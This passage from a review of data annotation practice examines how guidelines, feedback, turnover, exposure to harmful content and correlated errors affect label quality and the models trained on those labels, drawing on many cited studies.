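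Examples can also lead annotators to repeat the same patterns when they write new material. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing how well models understand language, most of them made up of questions written by annotators. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and 60.5% of the items in the finished dataset repeated it. In one dataset's section on how long events last, all three example questions used the words "how long", as did 87.6% of the collected questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration.

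Annotators seem to have copied the examples. The patterns became much less common when Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing annotators any examples. Gold questions wouldn't catch this shared error, because each question an annotator writes is good by itself and the problem is the lack of variety across questions.

The effect on models was clear in 2022, but smaller in larger models. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on items with the common pattern, then tested them on items with and without it. On average over the six datasets tested at both model sizes, the smaller model scored about 16% lower on items without the pattern, and the larger one 8% lower. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the same data would probably do less harm to a model today. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random sample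 from a growing pool of examples, so that any who copy what they see won't all copy the same thing.

### Support for preference comparisons

More recent evidence links the support annotators receive to the performance of the model trained on their labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on public benchmarks, then trained it further on preference comparisons that annotators had checked with different amounts of help.

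| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No additional comparisons | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for each comparison | 72.1 |
| Also a strict checking procedure, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The same annotators worked with all three levels of help, so differences between annotators can't explain the results. The scores came from benchmarks that other teams had built, which avoids the problem in Laux and colleagues' study, where the answer key matched one group's instructions.

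But the annotators checked a different batch of comparisons at each level of help. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gap between the first two levels is barely larger, so the benefit of the written guidelines is uncertain. The gain from the full procedure is much harder to attribute to the choice of batch.

The full procedure required annotators to look up facts and to have an AI model run any code, so some of the gain probably came from the tools. It also took time. Annotations in the project took from ten seconds to five minutes, and annotators on a piece rate would have little reason to spend five minutes on one comparison. Annotators could also say that they couldn't decide which answer was better, and the team then discarded the pair.

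### How a question improves a dataset

Nobody can foresee every case when writing a guideline. A client who wants labels for 10,000 building entrances might forget to mention handrails, for example. Rädsch and colleagues recommend starting with common cases and adding rare or conflicting ones as the work goes on. Annotators are usually the first to see these cases, and a feedback channel lets them tell the client. It can be as simple as the chat room and office hours that OpenAI has offered its annotators.

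1. An annotator comes to a ramp without a handrail and asks whether the entrance counts as barrier-free.
2. Someone who knows what the data is for decides that it doesn't.
3. The client adds this decision to the guideline, with a photograph, and tells all the annotators.
4. Someone finds the similar ramps that annotators have already labelled and corrects those labels.

The last step is easy to skip. If the question comes after annotators have labeled 4,000 photographs, and 5% of those show such ramps, 200 labels still depend on what each annotator guessed. Unless someone revises them, the model will learn from a dataset with inconsistent labels for the same kind of ramp.

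Piece rates discourage annotators from asking questions. An annotator who earns 10 cents for each 40-second label loses 75 cents in earnings by spending five minutes writing a question, and nothing by guessing. The client and all the other annotators benefit from the answer, but only the person who asked loses money, and they may wait a day for a reply. Paying annotators for the time they spend writing questions would largely solve this, though some would probably ask more than they needed to.

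The case for feedback channels rests more on this kind of reasoning and on annotators' reports than on experiments. Denton and colleagues recommend them partly because many annotators report that poor communication harms their work. *The Problems with Proxies* adds that the people who collect and annotate data know the most about how it was produced. A stronger test would give two groups of annotators the same guideline and let only one group ask questions.

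### Rejection without a reason

A client who rejects work without explaining why makes ambiguities harder to find. Harvey and colleagues cite 2025 research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that managers often treat all labels with low agreement as errors and refuse to pay large numbers of annotators. Widespread disagreement more likely means that the guideline is ambiguous or the items are impossible to label.

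In the handrail example, suppose seven of ten annotators call the ramps barrier-free and three don't. The three gave the labels the client wanted, but the client takes the majority answer as correct and rejects their work. They lose their pay and their approval ratings fall, but they can't tell whether they misread the guideline or the guideline was at fault. Next time, they will probably try to guess what everyone else will say. Agreement will rise, but the guideline still won't mention handrails.

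Denton and colleagues point out that clients keep full rights to the data they receive even if they reject it. When an unclear guideline leads to a rejection, annotators can therefore lose their pay while the client gets the labels for free. This gives the client little financial reason to find out whose fault the disagreement was.

Clients have some reasons not to explain every rejection. Explanations take time to write, and a detailed explanation about a gold question reveals the answer to anyone the annotator shares it with. But clients could still pay for items that many annotators disagree on, and reject work only from people who fail questions with obvious answers.

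### Working condition or task design

Supporters of the business case and of the engineering view can both cite the evidence on instructions. Laux and colleagues present clearer guidance as an investment in working conditions, and Partnership on AI's guidance for clients lists task and instruction design under "Worker-Oriented Considerations". Engineers see a guideline as part of the task, much like the labelling software.

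Other researchers divide task design from working conditions differently. *AAPOR short course 2026*, a set of slides on labels and survey methods, lists task design, pay and working conditions as separate influences on annotators. Beck's dissertation counts even payment as a design decision.

What a client would have to change matters more than the name. A client can replace a vague standard with clear rules without raising anyone's pay or making any job more secure. The gain of almost 11 points in Laux and colleagues' experiment is therefore not evidence that better pay or security improves data, and the engineering view predicts it at least as well as the business case does. The two points from the bonus are better evidence for the business case.

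Feedback depends much more on how clients treat annotators. Annotators are more likely to ask questions if they have paid time to do so, someone who will answer, and no fear of losing their account. A client can't provide any of that by rewriting the guideline. A badly written guideline also directly reduces annotators' earnings when a client refuses to pay those who misunderstood it.

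## Turnover and lost experience

If a client answers an annotator's question but never adds the answer to the guideline, only the people who heard it can apply it. Once they leave, their replacements have to ask again or guess. Many annotators stay in the job only a short time, according to the surveys in the United States and Kenya.

Experienced annotators know how to handle edge cases that the guideline leaves out, such as whether a loose board over a doorstep counts as a ramp. They also have a sense of where the client draws lines that no rule fixes exactly, such as how rude a comment must be to count as harassment. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a project in which annotators labeled online comments and discussed examples in weekly meetings. One annotator said the meetings helped with the harder comments. Someone who joins such a project late receives the guideline but has missed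 the earlier discussions.

Replacing annotators can also make a dataset inconsistent. Suppose an annotator leaves after labeling building entrances in Hamburg, and a successor who is stricter about steep ramps labels those in Munich. Both sets of labels may be defensible, but a model trained on them could learn that Munich is less accessible. Gold questions about clear cases wouldn't reveal the problem.

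### What each newcomer costs

Suppose annotators start at 75% accuracy, improve linearly to 88% by their 500th item, and then stay there. One annotator who labels 2,000 items averages 81.5% on the first 500 and 88% on the rest, or 86.4% overall, and makes about 273 mistakes. If four successive annotators label 500 items each instead, each leaves just as they finish learning, so together they average 81.5% and make 370 mistakes.

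On this curve, each newcomer makes 32.5 more mistakes in their first 500 items than a fully trained annotator would (half of 13% of 500). That lowers the newcomer's average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points if they leave after 500 items, but by only 0.3 points if they stay for 10,000, so turnover does most harm when people leave soon after they have learned the job.

The length of the learning period matters just as much. If annotators reached 88% after 50 items, the gap between one annotator and four would shrink from 4.9 points to half a point. The time each item takes also matters, because 500 items take less than a day at 40 seconds each but more than two working weeks at ten minutes each.

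### Practice with and without feedback

Some annotators do improve this much. In *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures*, Nagy, Marterer and colleagues (2022) had students mark fractures on 100 children's X-rays a day for ten days. Three students working alone and three pairs went over their mistakes with a radiologist every day. Another student working alone got no feedback until the end.

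The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 if the annotator marks every fracture and nothing else.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with daily feedback (average of six) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| F1 without feedback (one student) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Fractures missed, with feedback (average of six) | 39 | 17 | 3 |
| Fractures missed, without feedback | 36 | 36 | 39 |

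Almost three-quarters of the improvement in F1 came after a single round of feedback. The student who got no feedback labelled 1,000 X-rays and missed about as many fractures at the end as at the beginning. This was only one student, who may have been a slow learner, but the result suggests that experience helps annotators much less if nobody tells them what they got wrong.

Newcomers also take up experts' time. On the first day, the radiologists needed 22.7 seconds per image to correct the work of students who were getting feedback, about as long as they took to label an image themselves. By the tenth day, they needed 8.9 seconds. If a newcomer replaces a trained student, the radiologists again save almost no time at first.

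Feedback may be uncommon elsewhere. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of papers that introduce datasets, found that 18% reported training their annotators and 8% reported giving them feedback. The real figures are probably higher, since researchers don't always report either practice.

Outlining seems harder to learn than recognising. Nagy and colleagues' students learned to spot fractures but still drew boxes that matched the radiologists' boxes poorly. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs* (2023), McNeil, Parks and colleagues asked users of a phone app to outline diseased skin. They found no significant improvement over each person's first 100 images of affected skin. The researchers randomly assigned users to see the correct outline after one image in four or one in 14. The pooled outlines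 from the group with more feedback were somewhat better, with a Dice coefficient of 0.8 compared with 0.7. Feedback may have helped within the first few images, too early for the learning curve to show it, or it may have made people take more care.

Judgments about language improve less clearly with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify manipulation techniques such as flattery in invented dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the same 30 again. They worked faster the second time (5.9 minutes a text, down from 6.6) and felt more competent. Agreement between annotators hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, went from 0.319 to 0.327. Agreement rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts and stayed flat among the teachers, parents and teenagers.

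Markiewicz and colleagues also tested the labels on AI models. DeepSeek-V3.2, given 30 labelled texts as examples, scored 0.521 with labels from the first round and 0.536 with labels from the second. The score measures how much the model's list of techniques overlaps with the annotators'. A smaller model trained on the labels gained even less, from 0.268 to 0.275. But the test answers came from texts that the same 25 people had labelled between the two rounds. The later labels may have done better because they matched the annotators' settled habits, whether or not those habits were right.

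### Months of simple tasks

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, provide the best evidence against a large learning effect. They examined about nine million annotations made over three to nine months by Mechanical Turk workers, who described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers compared each worker's early and late work on a task, including only workers who had completed at least 100 batches of it.

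| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Practice made the checkers about 25% faster, but none of them became much more accurate. Months of repetition didn't make them much worse either, though the researchers had expected it to.

Hata and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a majority of other annotators, so a mistake that most annotators made would count as correct. They checked 1,000 of the majority decisions themselves and agreed with 98.2%, so this probably didn't distort the results much.

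A person's average on the first five batches predicted their accuracy at the end with a typical error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when the overall average was used as the guess for everyone. Hata and colleagues did notice a brief learning curve in many people's first few batches, but five batches of the writing task contain only 70 questions. The 50-item version of the example is therefore more realistic for this work than the 500-item version.

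These annotators had little to learn, because they already had approval ratings of at least 95% and most adults can tell whether a zebra has stripes. Finding a hairline fracture in a child's wrist takes knowledge that the students didn't have on their first day. The engineering view is therefore well supported for simple tasks, where a client who loses an annotator loses some speed but little accuracy.

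Staying longer also made people's writing slightly more repetitive. The share of two-word phrases that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions. A few people ended up writing nearly the same sentences for every image. A client who wants variety might benefit from some newcomers.

### Learning or selection

Annotators' average accuracy can rise over time even if no one improves, because the least accurate may leave first. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), users of a labelling app competed for cash prizes by classifying ultrasound clips, and often saw the correct answer immediately after responding. Their average accuracy rose to 80–81% after about 75 test clips. That average excluded anyone who had already quit, and people who keep losing a contest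 have good reason to quit.

A subgroup of 114 more skilled users started higher, improved less and finished at about the same level. This fits the idea that part of the overall rise came from weaker users leaving. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because Duggan and colleagues counted users as skilled if they had reached 80% accuracy at some point, which favours people who had improved. The studies of X-rays and manipulation avoid this problem because they followed the same people throughout.

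Hata and colleagues saw selection directly in an experiment with 1,134 annotators who checked descriptions of images. To have their work accepted, some annotators needed to have answered at least 96% of their last 30 gold questions correctly, while others needed only 70%. Some could see their score and the required standard. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference, so the stricter standard didn't make people more careful. But of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Almost everyone who could see that they needed 70% kept working after falling below 96%, and many climbed back above it.

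A standard that allows only one mistake in 30 also drives away good annotators. Someone who is right 95% of the time will make two or more mistakes in about 45% of sets of 30 by chance. The client then has to replace them, and the replacements may be worse. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) recruited people in several rounds to find paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks during training and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain this, but they recruited everyone at once for later studies.

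### Stable teams can drift

Labels can become less consistent even when the same annotators stay. The three students who labelled Setswana tweets for Abdulmumin and colleagues stayed for the whole project, but their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention. Their worst batches coincided with tests and the end of term.

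They may also have worked less closely together. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The software hid their labels from one another, but 0.98 is high enough to suspect that they sometimes sat together and talked. If so, some of the later decline came from losing that contact.

Individual annotators also change their minds. When Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators relabeled the same texts after a few weeks, they kept on average only 65% of their original labels for each technique. Some of the changes were probably improvements, but the early and late parts of such a dataset still follow different standards, as they would if a new annotator had taken over.

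### When a few people produce most of the data

Losing one annotator can take a lot of experience out of a project when a few people produce much of the data. OpenAI used 56 contractors to train WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web, and the top five provided around half the data (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). The contractors produced about 6,200 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each, and 21,500 preference comparisons, which took around ten. That is more than 5,000 hours of work, so the top five probably spent about 500 hours each, or three months of full-time work. OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour and began with a paid trial.

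Such concentration is common. In Hata and colleagues' data, the most active 20% of annotators did about 90% of the work. Some clients concentrate the work deliberately. For *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), researchers kept a list of annotators who did well and eventually sent all the remaining work to them. One of the 18 participants completed 24 batches of 90 items.

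Annotators' job security is more valuable to the client when a few people produce much of the data. In WebGPT, the top five annotators each supplied roughly a tenth of the data on average. If one of them leaves halfway through, the client loses someone who has had hundreds of hours to learn its standards. But if that person has misunderstood the guideline from the start, a tenth of the data may contain the same mistake, and keeping them on will add more errors.

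### Mass dismissals and cancelled projects

Sama, a data vendor that has worked for Meta and OpenAI, planned to lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November the company began winding down, and it told creditors it was selling its assets, according to Perrigo (2026) in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Even before these cuts, when it was called Samasource, the company said it wanted workers to move on within two years, according to Vota (2026) in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*.

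No public evidence shows how the layoffs or the liquidation affected anyone's data. Labels that Sama had already delivered didn't get worse when the annotators lost their jobs. Any harm would have come during the notice period, if annotators stopped taking care, or afterwards, if a client gave the same work to a new team.

A mass dismissal could do more damage than the same number of ordinary departures. When people leave one at a time, the weaker annotators may go first, and those who remain can teach the newcomers. A mass dismissal removes good and bad annotators alike, including everyone who remembers how the team handled difficult cases. A client that had kept only its better annotators then has to rely on unselected replacements until it has tested them.

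Insecurity can also affect the work of people who still have a job. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her another, evaluating conversations between users and a chatbot. The introductory meeting was at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. 凤凰网 reports that she was so shaken by losing the first job that she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Nobody has published a comparison of her evaluations from the start and end of that shift that would show whether their quality fell.

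## Distress and fatigue from harmful content

Anyone who labels chatbot conversations late into the evening will get tired. Someone who spends the same hours labelling videos of torture may also become distressed, get used to the material or start looking away from it, and each of these reactions would affect the labels differently.

People who watch for something rare tend to miss more of it the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Tired annotators' mistakes are therefore mostly missed threats rather than false alarms. They rarely all miss the same threat, so a majority vote catches more threats than a single annotator does, unless each of them misses more than half. If three annotators each miss 60% independently, a majority vote misses about 65%.

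Desensitisation is the weakening of a person's reaction to something they see repeatedly. An annotator who has read insults all week may start to see the milder ones as normal conversation and label them harmless. If a whole team reads similar material, its members may all become more lenient about the same borderline comments. Combining their labels wouldn't remove this error, because they would all share it.

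Avoidance means rushing through disturbing material or not looking at it properly. Whether annotators then remove too much or too little depends on which label they can give without looking closely. An annotator who removes every bloody image after a glance will also remove news photographs, and one who skips the end of a video may miss violence in it. Annotators who take the same shortcut will make the same mistakes.

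### Harm to people

Most of the research is on content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a platform. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month.

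People who are already struggling may find more of the content distressing, which could explain some of that difference. Still, the results largely match those of earlier anonymous surveys, and the 80% response rate makes it less likely that mainly the most distressed moderators replied.

Tasks that sound harmless can also upset annotators. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a report from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, that labelling news articles gave some annotators nightmares.

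Even a short session can affect people's mood. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. Those who saw the original comments took 18 minutes on average, and their mood score fell from 12 to 2 on a scale from −24 to 24. Nobody did the task with only harmless comments, so boredom may explain part of the drop.

There is much less evidence of harm to labels. Spence and DeMarco didn't measure accuracy. A third of their respondents said the company's wellbeing service had made them more productive, but that may only mean they worked faster.

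### Long sessions and breaks

To protect annotators' mental health, researchers studying messages that spread fear of Muslims in India told them to take regular breaks and not to do all the labelling in one sitting (*Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, 2021). *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that annotators sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets. The researchers left out later tweets partly because of possible signs of fatigue.

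Experiments on breaks have mostly measured feelings. In *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and some saw pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks. The pictures did little to help. Moderators who had done the job longer had stronger negative feelings, the opposite of what we would expect if they had gone numb. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions*, pleasant videos shown between the ones people had to moderate did reduce negative feelings.

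A client could test for tiredness and desensitisation by showing annotators some items twice without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, did this with harmless text. Two annotators marked passages as annoying or not, and each saw 80 passages a second time without being told. On the repeats, one annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, as we would expect from random error. The other annotator called 5.6% of recent passages annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session probably doesn't explain the difference.

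Desensitisation should mostly change labels from harmful to harmless, while occasional slips should change them in both directions. The annotators saw the passages in random order, so any drift in their labelling was spread across all kinds of passage. If a client puts all the threats at the end, the labels could make threats look less harmful than insults, because annotators had become more lenient by then.

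### Blurred and greyscale images

Some platforms let moderators blur images or remove the colour. If distress makes moderators less accurate, making images less upsetting might improve their labels, but blurring also hides details they need.

Das and colleagues compared six ways of showing images to people on Mechanical Turk. Each person sorted nine images into categories such as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw images with a fixed blur. Others started with a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, or remove from small areas by clicking or hovering.

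| Image shown | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel burned out by this work |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 32% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 16% |
| Blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Blur removed by clicking | 1.6 points lower | 46% |
| Blur removed by hovering | 0.4 points higher | 21% |

None of the adjustable designs differed significantly from unblurred images in accuracy. The hover design significantly reduced a combined measure of emotional exhaustion, while repeated clicking seems to have made the work more tiring. But a test with nine images is a poor guide to the effects of a full working day.

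Google tried simpler changes with its own moderators in 2019. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan had them review normal images for two weeks, then greyscale or blurred ones for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur, while negative feelings didn't change with either. According to Park and colleagues, the moderators' performance didn't suffer. No group stayed on normal images, so the changes in mood could have had other causes.

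Larger experiments have since cast doubt on the benefit. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 mostly disturbing images in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups, and unwanted memories of the images were about equally common. In a second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves. Many of the 110 who picked blur or greyscale believed it had softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety worsened as much as everyone else's.

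On 14 images that clearly broke the rules, every group averaged between 13.4 and 13.7 correct answers. This is weak evidence that blur doesn't reduce accuracy, because the researchers had chosen images that almost everyone agreed on, adjusted the blur until pilot participants could recognise the content, and excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. A loss of accuracy on difficult images wouldn't have shown up.

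Half of those who chose the original images said they wanted to judge accurately. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, professional moderators have a stronger reason to refuse protection, since their employers may expect 98% accuracy.

None of these experiments can isolate the effect of distress on labels, because blurring the images changes both how people feel and how much they can see. A better experiment would show everyone the same clear images and vary only what they saw beforehand.

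### Softer words and lower scores

Park and colleagues tried a similar approach with text. One group saw the comments with the target hidden, another saw offensive expressions paraphrased, and a third saw both changes but could reveal the original words. None of these groups was in a better mood or less tired afterward than the group that saw the original comments.

| | Original | Target hidden | Paraphrased | Both, with option to reveal |
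|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Average minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |

The differences in accuracy and in the share of hateful comments deleted weren't statistically significant. But each group had only 20 people, and individuals in the original group deleted anywhere from 5% to 98% of the hateful comments, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point effect. The evidence that the paraphrased comments took longer is clearer, and an annotator paid per comment would earn about 30% less per hour with them.

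All three altered versions significantly lowered the severity ratings. If a developer trains a model on such ratings, protecting annotators this way could make all of them understate how hateful the original comments are. The altered text would cause this error even if the annotators felt well.

Judging from the figures, people missed about 19 of the hateful original comments and wrongly deleted only two harmless ones. Desensitisation would probably make people miss more hate, a mistake newcomers already make.

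Some people who saw the original comments worried that reading them had changed their opinions. One began to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested a related worry: whether moderators are more likely to believe a headline they have seen before. In their experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 news headlines about COVID-19 were, then judged the accuracy of those 16 and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

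This shift is small and in a common direction, and it affected true and false headlines about equally. It also didn't depend on upsetting material, so counselling or rest would be unlikely to prevent it. In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, asking people to judge a headline's accuracy when they first saw it protected them from believing false claims more when they saw them again. This fix changed the question people answered but not their other working conditions, which is consistent with the engineering view.

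### When exposure improves judgment

Seeing a lot of harmful material could also make annotators more accurate. They might learn coded insults that a newcomer would miss. They might also stop mistaking medical photographs for violence, in which case a drop in the number of items they label harmful could be a sign of expertise.

Suppose a new annotator judges 100 posts, half of them harmful, and flags 42 harmful posts and 18 harmless ones. A year later, the same person flags only 50 posts in a similar batch. If 46 of those are harmful, accuracy has risen from 74% to 92%. If only 37 are harmful, accuracy is still 74%, and the annotator has simply become more lenient. A client who tracks only the number of flags can't tell these cases apart, but could do so by checking the annotator's answers to both harmful and harmless gold questions.

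Lin and colleagues' data offer a little support for the idea that expertise helps moderators tell true headlines from false ones. In their first experiment, moderators rated true headlines 0.66 higher than false ones, while the gap in the general population was 0.28 in India and 0.42 in the Philippines. But the moderators' gap in the second experiment was only 0.40, and the company may have hired people who were already good at telling the two apart. The studies of image descriptions and X-rays also suggest that practice without feedback may not improve accuracy much.

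Exposure to harmful content might also drive away some of the annotators best able to judge it. A member of a targeted group may recognise an insult that others miss, but may also find it more painful. Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) worried that queer annotators face concentrated exposure to homophobic and transphobic hatred. This was a small group's opinion, and nobody measured whether such annotators left or whether the labels changed.

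### The hypothesis of rater state bias

Distress might also affect people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and take longer to move on to advice. The strain may come from labelling harmful content earlier, or from comparing answers to prompts about abuse or self-harm.

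The proposal has a simple formula:

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the probability that an unstrained annotator prefers the more comforting of two answers, δ is the change in that probability caused by strain, f is the share of labels from strained annotators, and p̄ is the resulting probability across all labels. As an illustration, suppose unstrained annotators choose the comforting answer half the time, strain adds 15 percentage points, and a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators. Then p̄ is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the extra three points, and a reward model could learn them as a real preference.

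The shift δ can differ between prompts. It should be near zero for a question about train times and larger for one about bereavement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The more distressing content annotators have seen, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
- Affected models are especially comforting on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and much less so on neutral questions.
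- Models trained with annotators under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a user is in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to advice or other help.
- When a prompt could call for either emotional support or a safety refusal, affected models lean towards support.

Only a test of the first prediction would measure annotators' preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the other predictions could come true because a developer deliberately made its chatbot warm. They call their account a hypothesis and say they have no direct evidence that preference annotators changed in this way. Their planned pilot compares three versions of the open model Tulu 3, whose training used preference ratings from GPT-4o. The pilot can test whether their measures of comforting language work, but not whether strained annotators caused that language.

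The predicted direction is the most speculative part. An annotator who has read about self-harm all day might prefer more comforting answers, or might lose patience with them and choose the shortest reply. If strain pushed different annotators in opposite directions, the average δ could be close to zero even though individual labels had changed.

### Why outsiders can't test it

A test would need to follow the same annotators over time and record what they had labelled before each comparison, when they took breaks and how much work they had. Researchers outside the companies usually get only the prompts, the answers and the annotators' choices, sometimes with timestamps. They often can't tell which labels came from the same person, or whether that person had been labelling violent videos earlier that day.

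Companies have reasons not to publish more research on their employees' mental health. Spence and DeMarco note that doing so could help competitors, bring bad publicity or expose a company to legal claims. Meta has already settled a case in which moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury.

Even complete records could make an effect of experience look like an effect of distress if a vendor gives the most upsetting prompts to its most experienced annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments that compare annotators under neutral and stressful conditions, but these would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people. If annotators already work with harmful content and compare chatbot answers on the same day, a vendor could randomly assign some to compare answers before the harmful content and others afterwards, then check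 whether their preferences differ. This would not add to their exposure.

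## When errors cancel out and when they do not

If bad working conditions cause wrong labels, the harm depends mostly on how many annotators make the same mistake on the same item. Clients pool answers, check annotators and train models that tolerate some noise, so mistakes that few annotators share may hardly matter.

### Majority votes

Suppose annotators each label an item correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

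0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If annotators are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, a vote of five 83.7%, and a vote of 25 about 98%. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) shows more generally that if annotators do better than guessing on average, a large enough group can almost certainly label every item correctly.

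Majority voting is not guaranteed to correct annotators' mistakes if those mistakes are concentrated on particular items. Suppose annotators get 95% right on 80 ordinary photographs of building entrances, but only 20% right on 20 photographs of ramps without handrails, because the guideline doesn't mention handrails. Their average is 80%. If the mistakes were spread evenly, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. Instead, the vote is right on 99.9% of the ordinary entrances and 6% of the ramps, or 81% overall. The client pays for five times as many labels and gains one percentage point of accuracy. Voting lowers accuracy on the ramps because it favors the answer most annotators give, which in this case is wrong.

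### What a correlated group is worth

Statisticians describe partly shared errors with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if annotators' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. A group of n annotators is then worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between annotators' errors is 0.5, five annotators are worth about 1.7 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this number never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, however large the group. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand annotators are worth only about ten independent ones.

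Errors cancel out better when annotators don't all share the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example in which a thousand annotators are divided into groups of 200, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. Together they are worth about 48 independent annotators. Dividing the work among five vendors could therefore help much more than hiring extra people at one, provided the client doesn't send all five the same faulty guideline. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who compare chatbot answers.

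Correlated errors don't always make the pooled label wrong. Suppose the air conditioning breaks and the whole team's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% for an afternoon. Their mistakes are now correlated, but most people still get each item right, so a majority vote with enough people would recover the correct labels. *Odds Law* proves that voting fails, however many people vote, only on items where the shared cause pushes the group's accuracy below 50%, as the missing handrail rule does.

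### Pooling at OpenAI

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked annotators to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post for an OpenAI project to train a summarising model. A single annotator's choice matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators matched it 77% of the time.

If the researchers were always right and annotators erred independently, three annotators should have reached about 81%, four points more than they did. But the researchers can't always have been right, since they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time on another part of the data, so shared error among the annotators may not explain the gap.

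Suppose instead that annotators and researchers each pick the better summary 83% of the time, independently. Any two of them would then agree 72% of the time, as observed. The majority of three annotators would be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher also makes mistakes. That is close enough to the observed 77% that independent errors alone could explain the data. The data don't rule out shared errors, though, because a mistake common to annotators and researchers would look like agreement.

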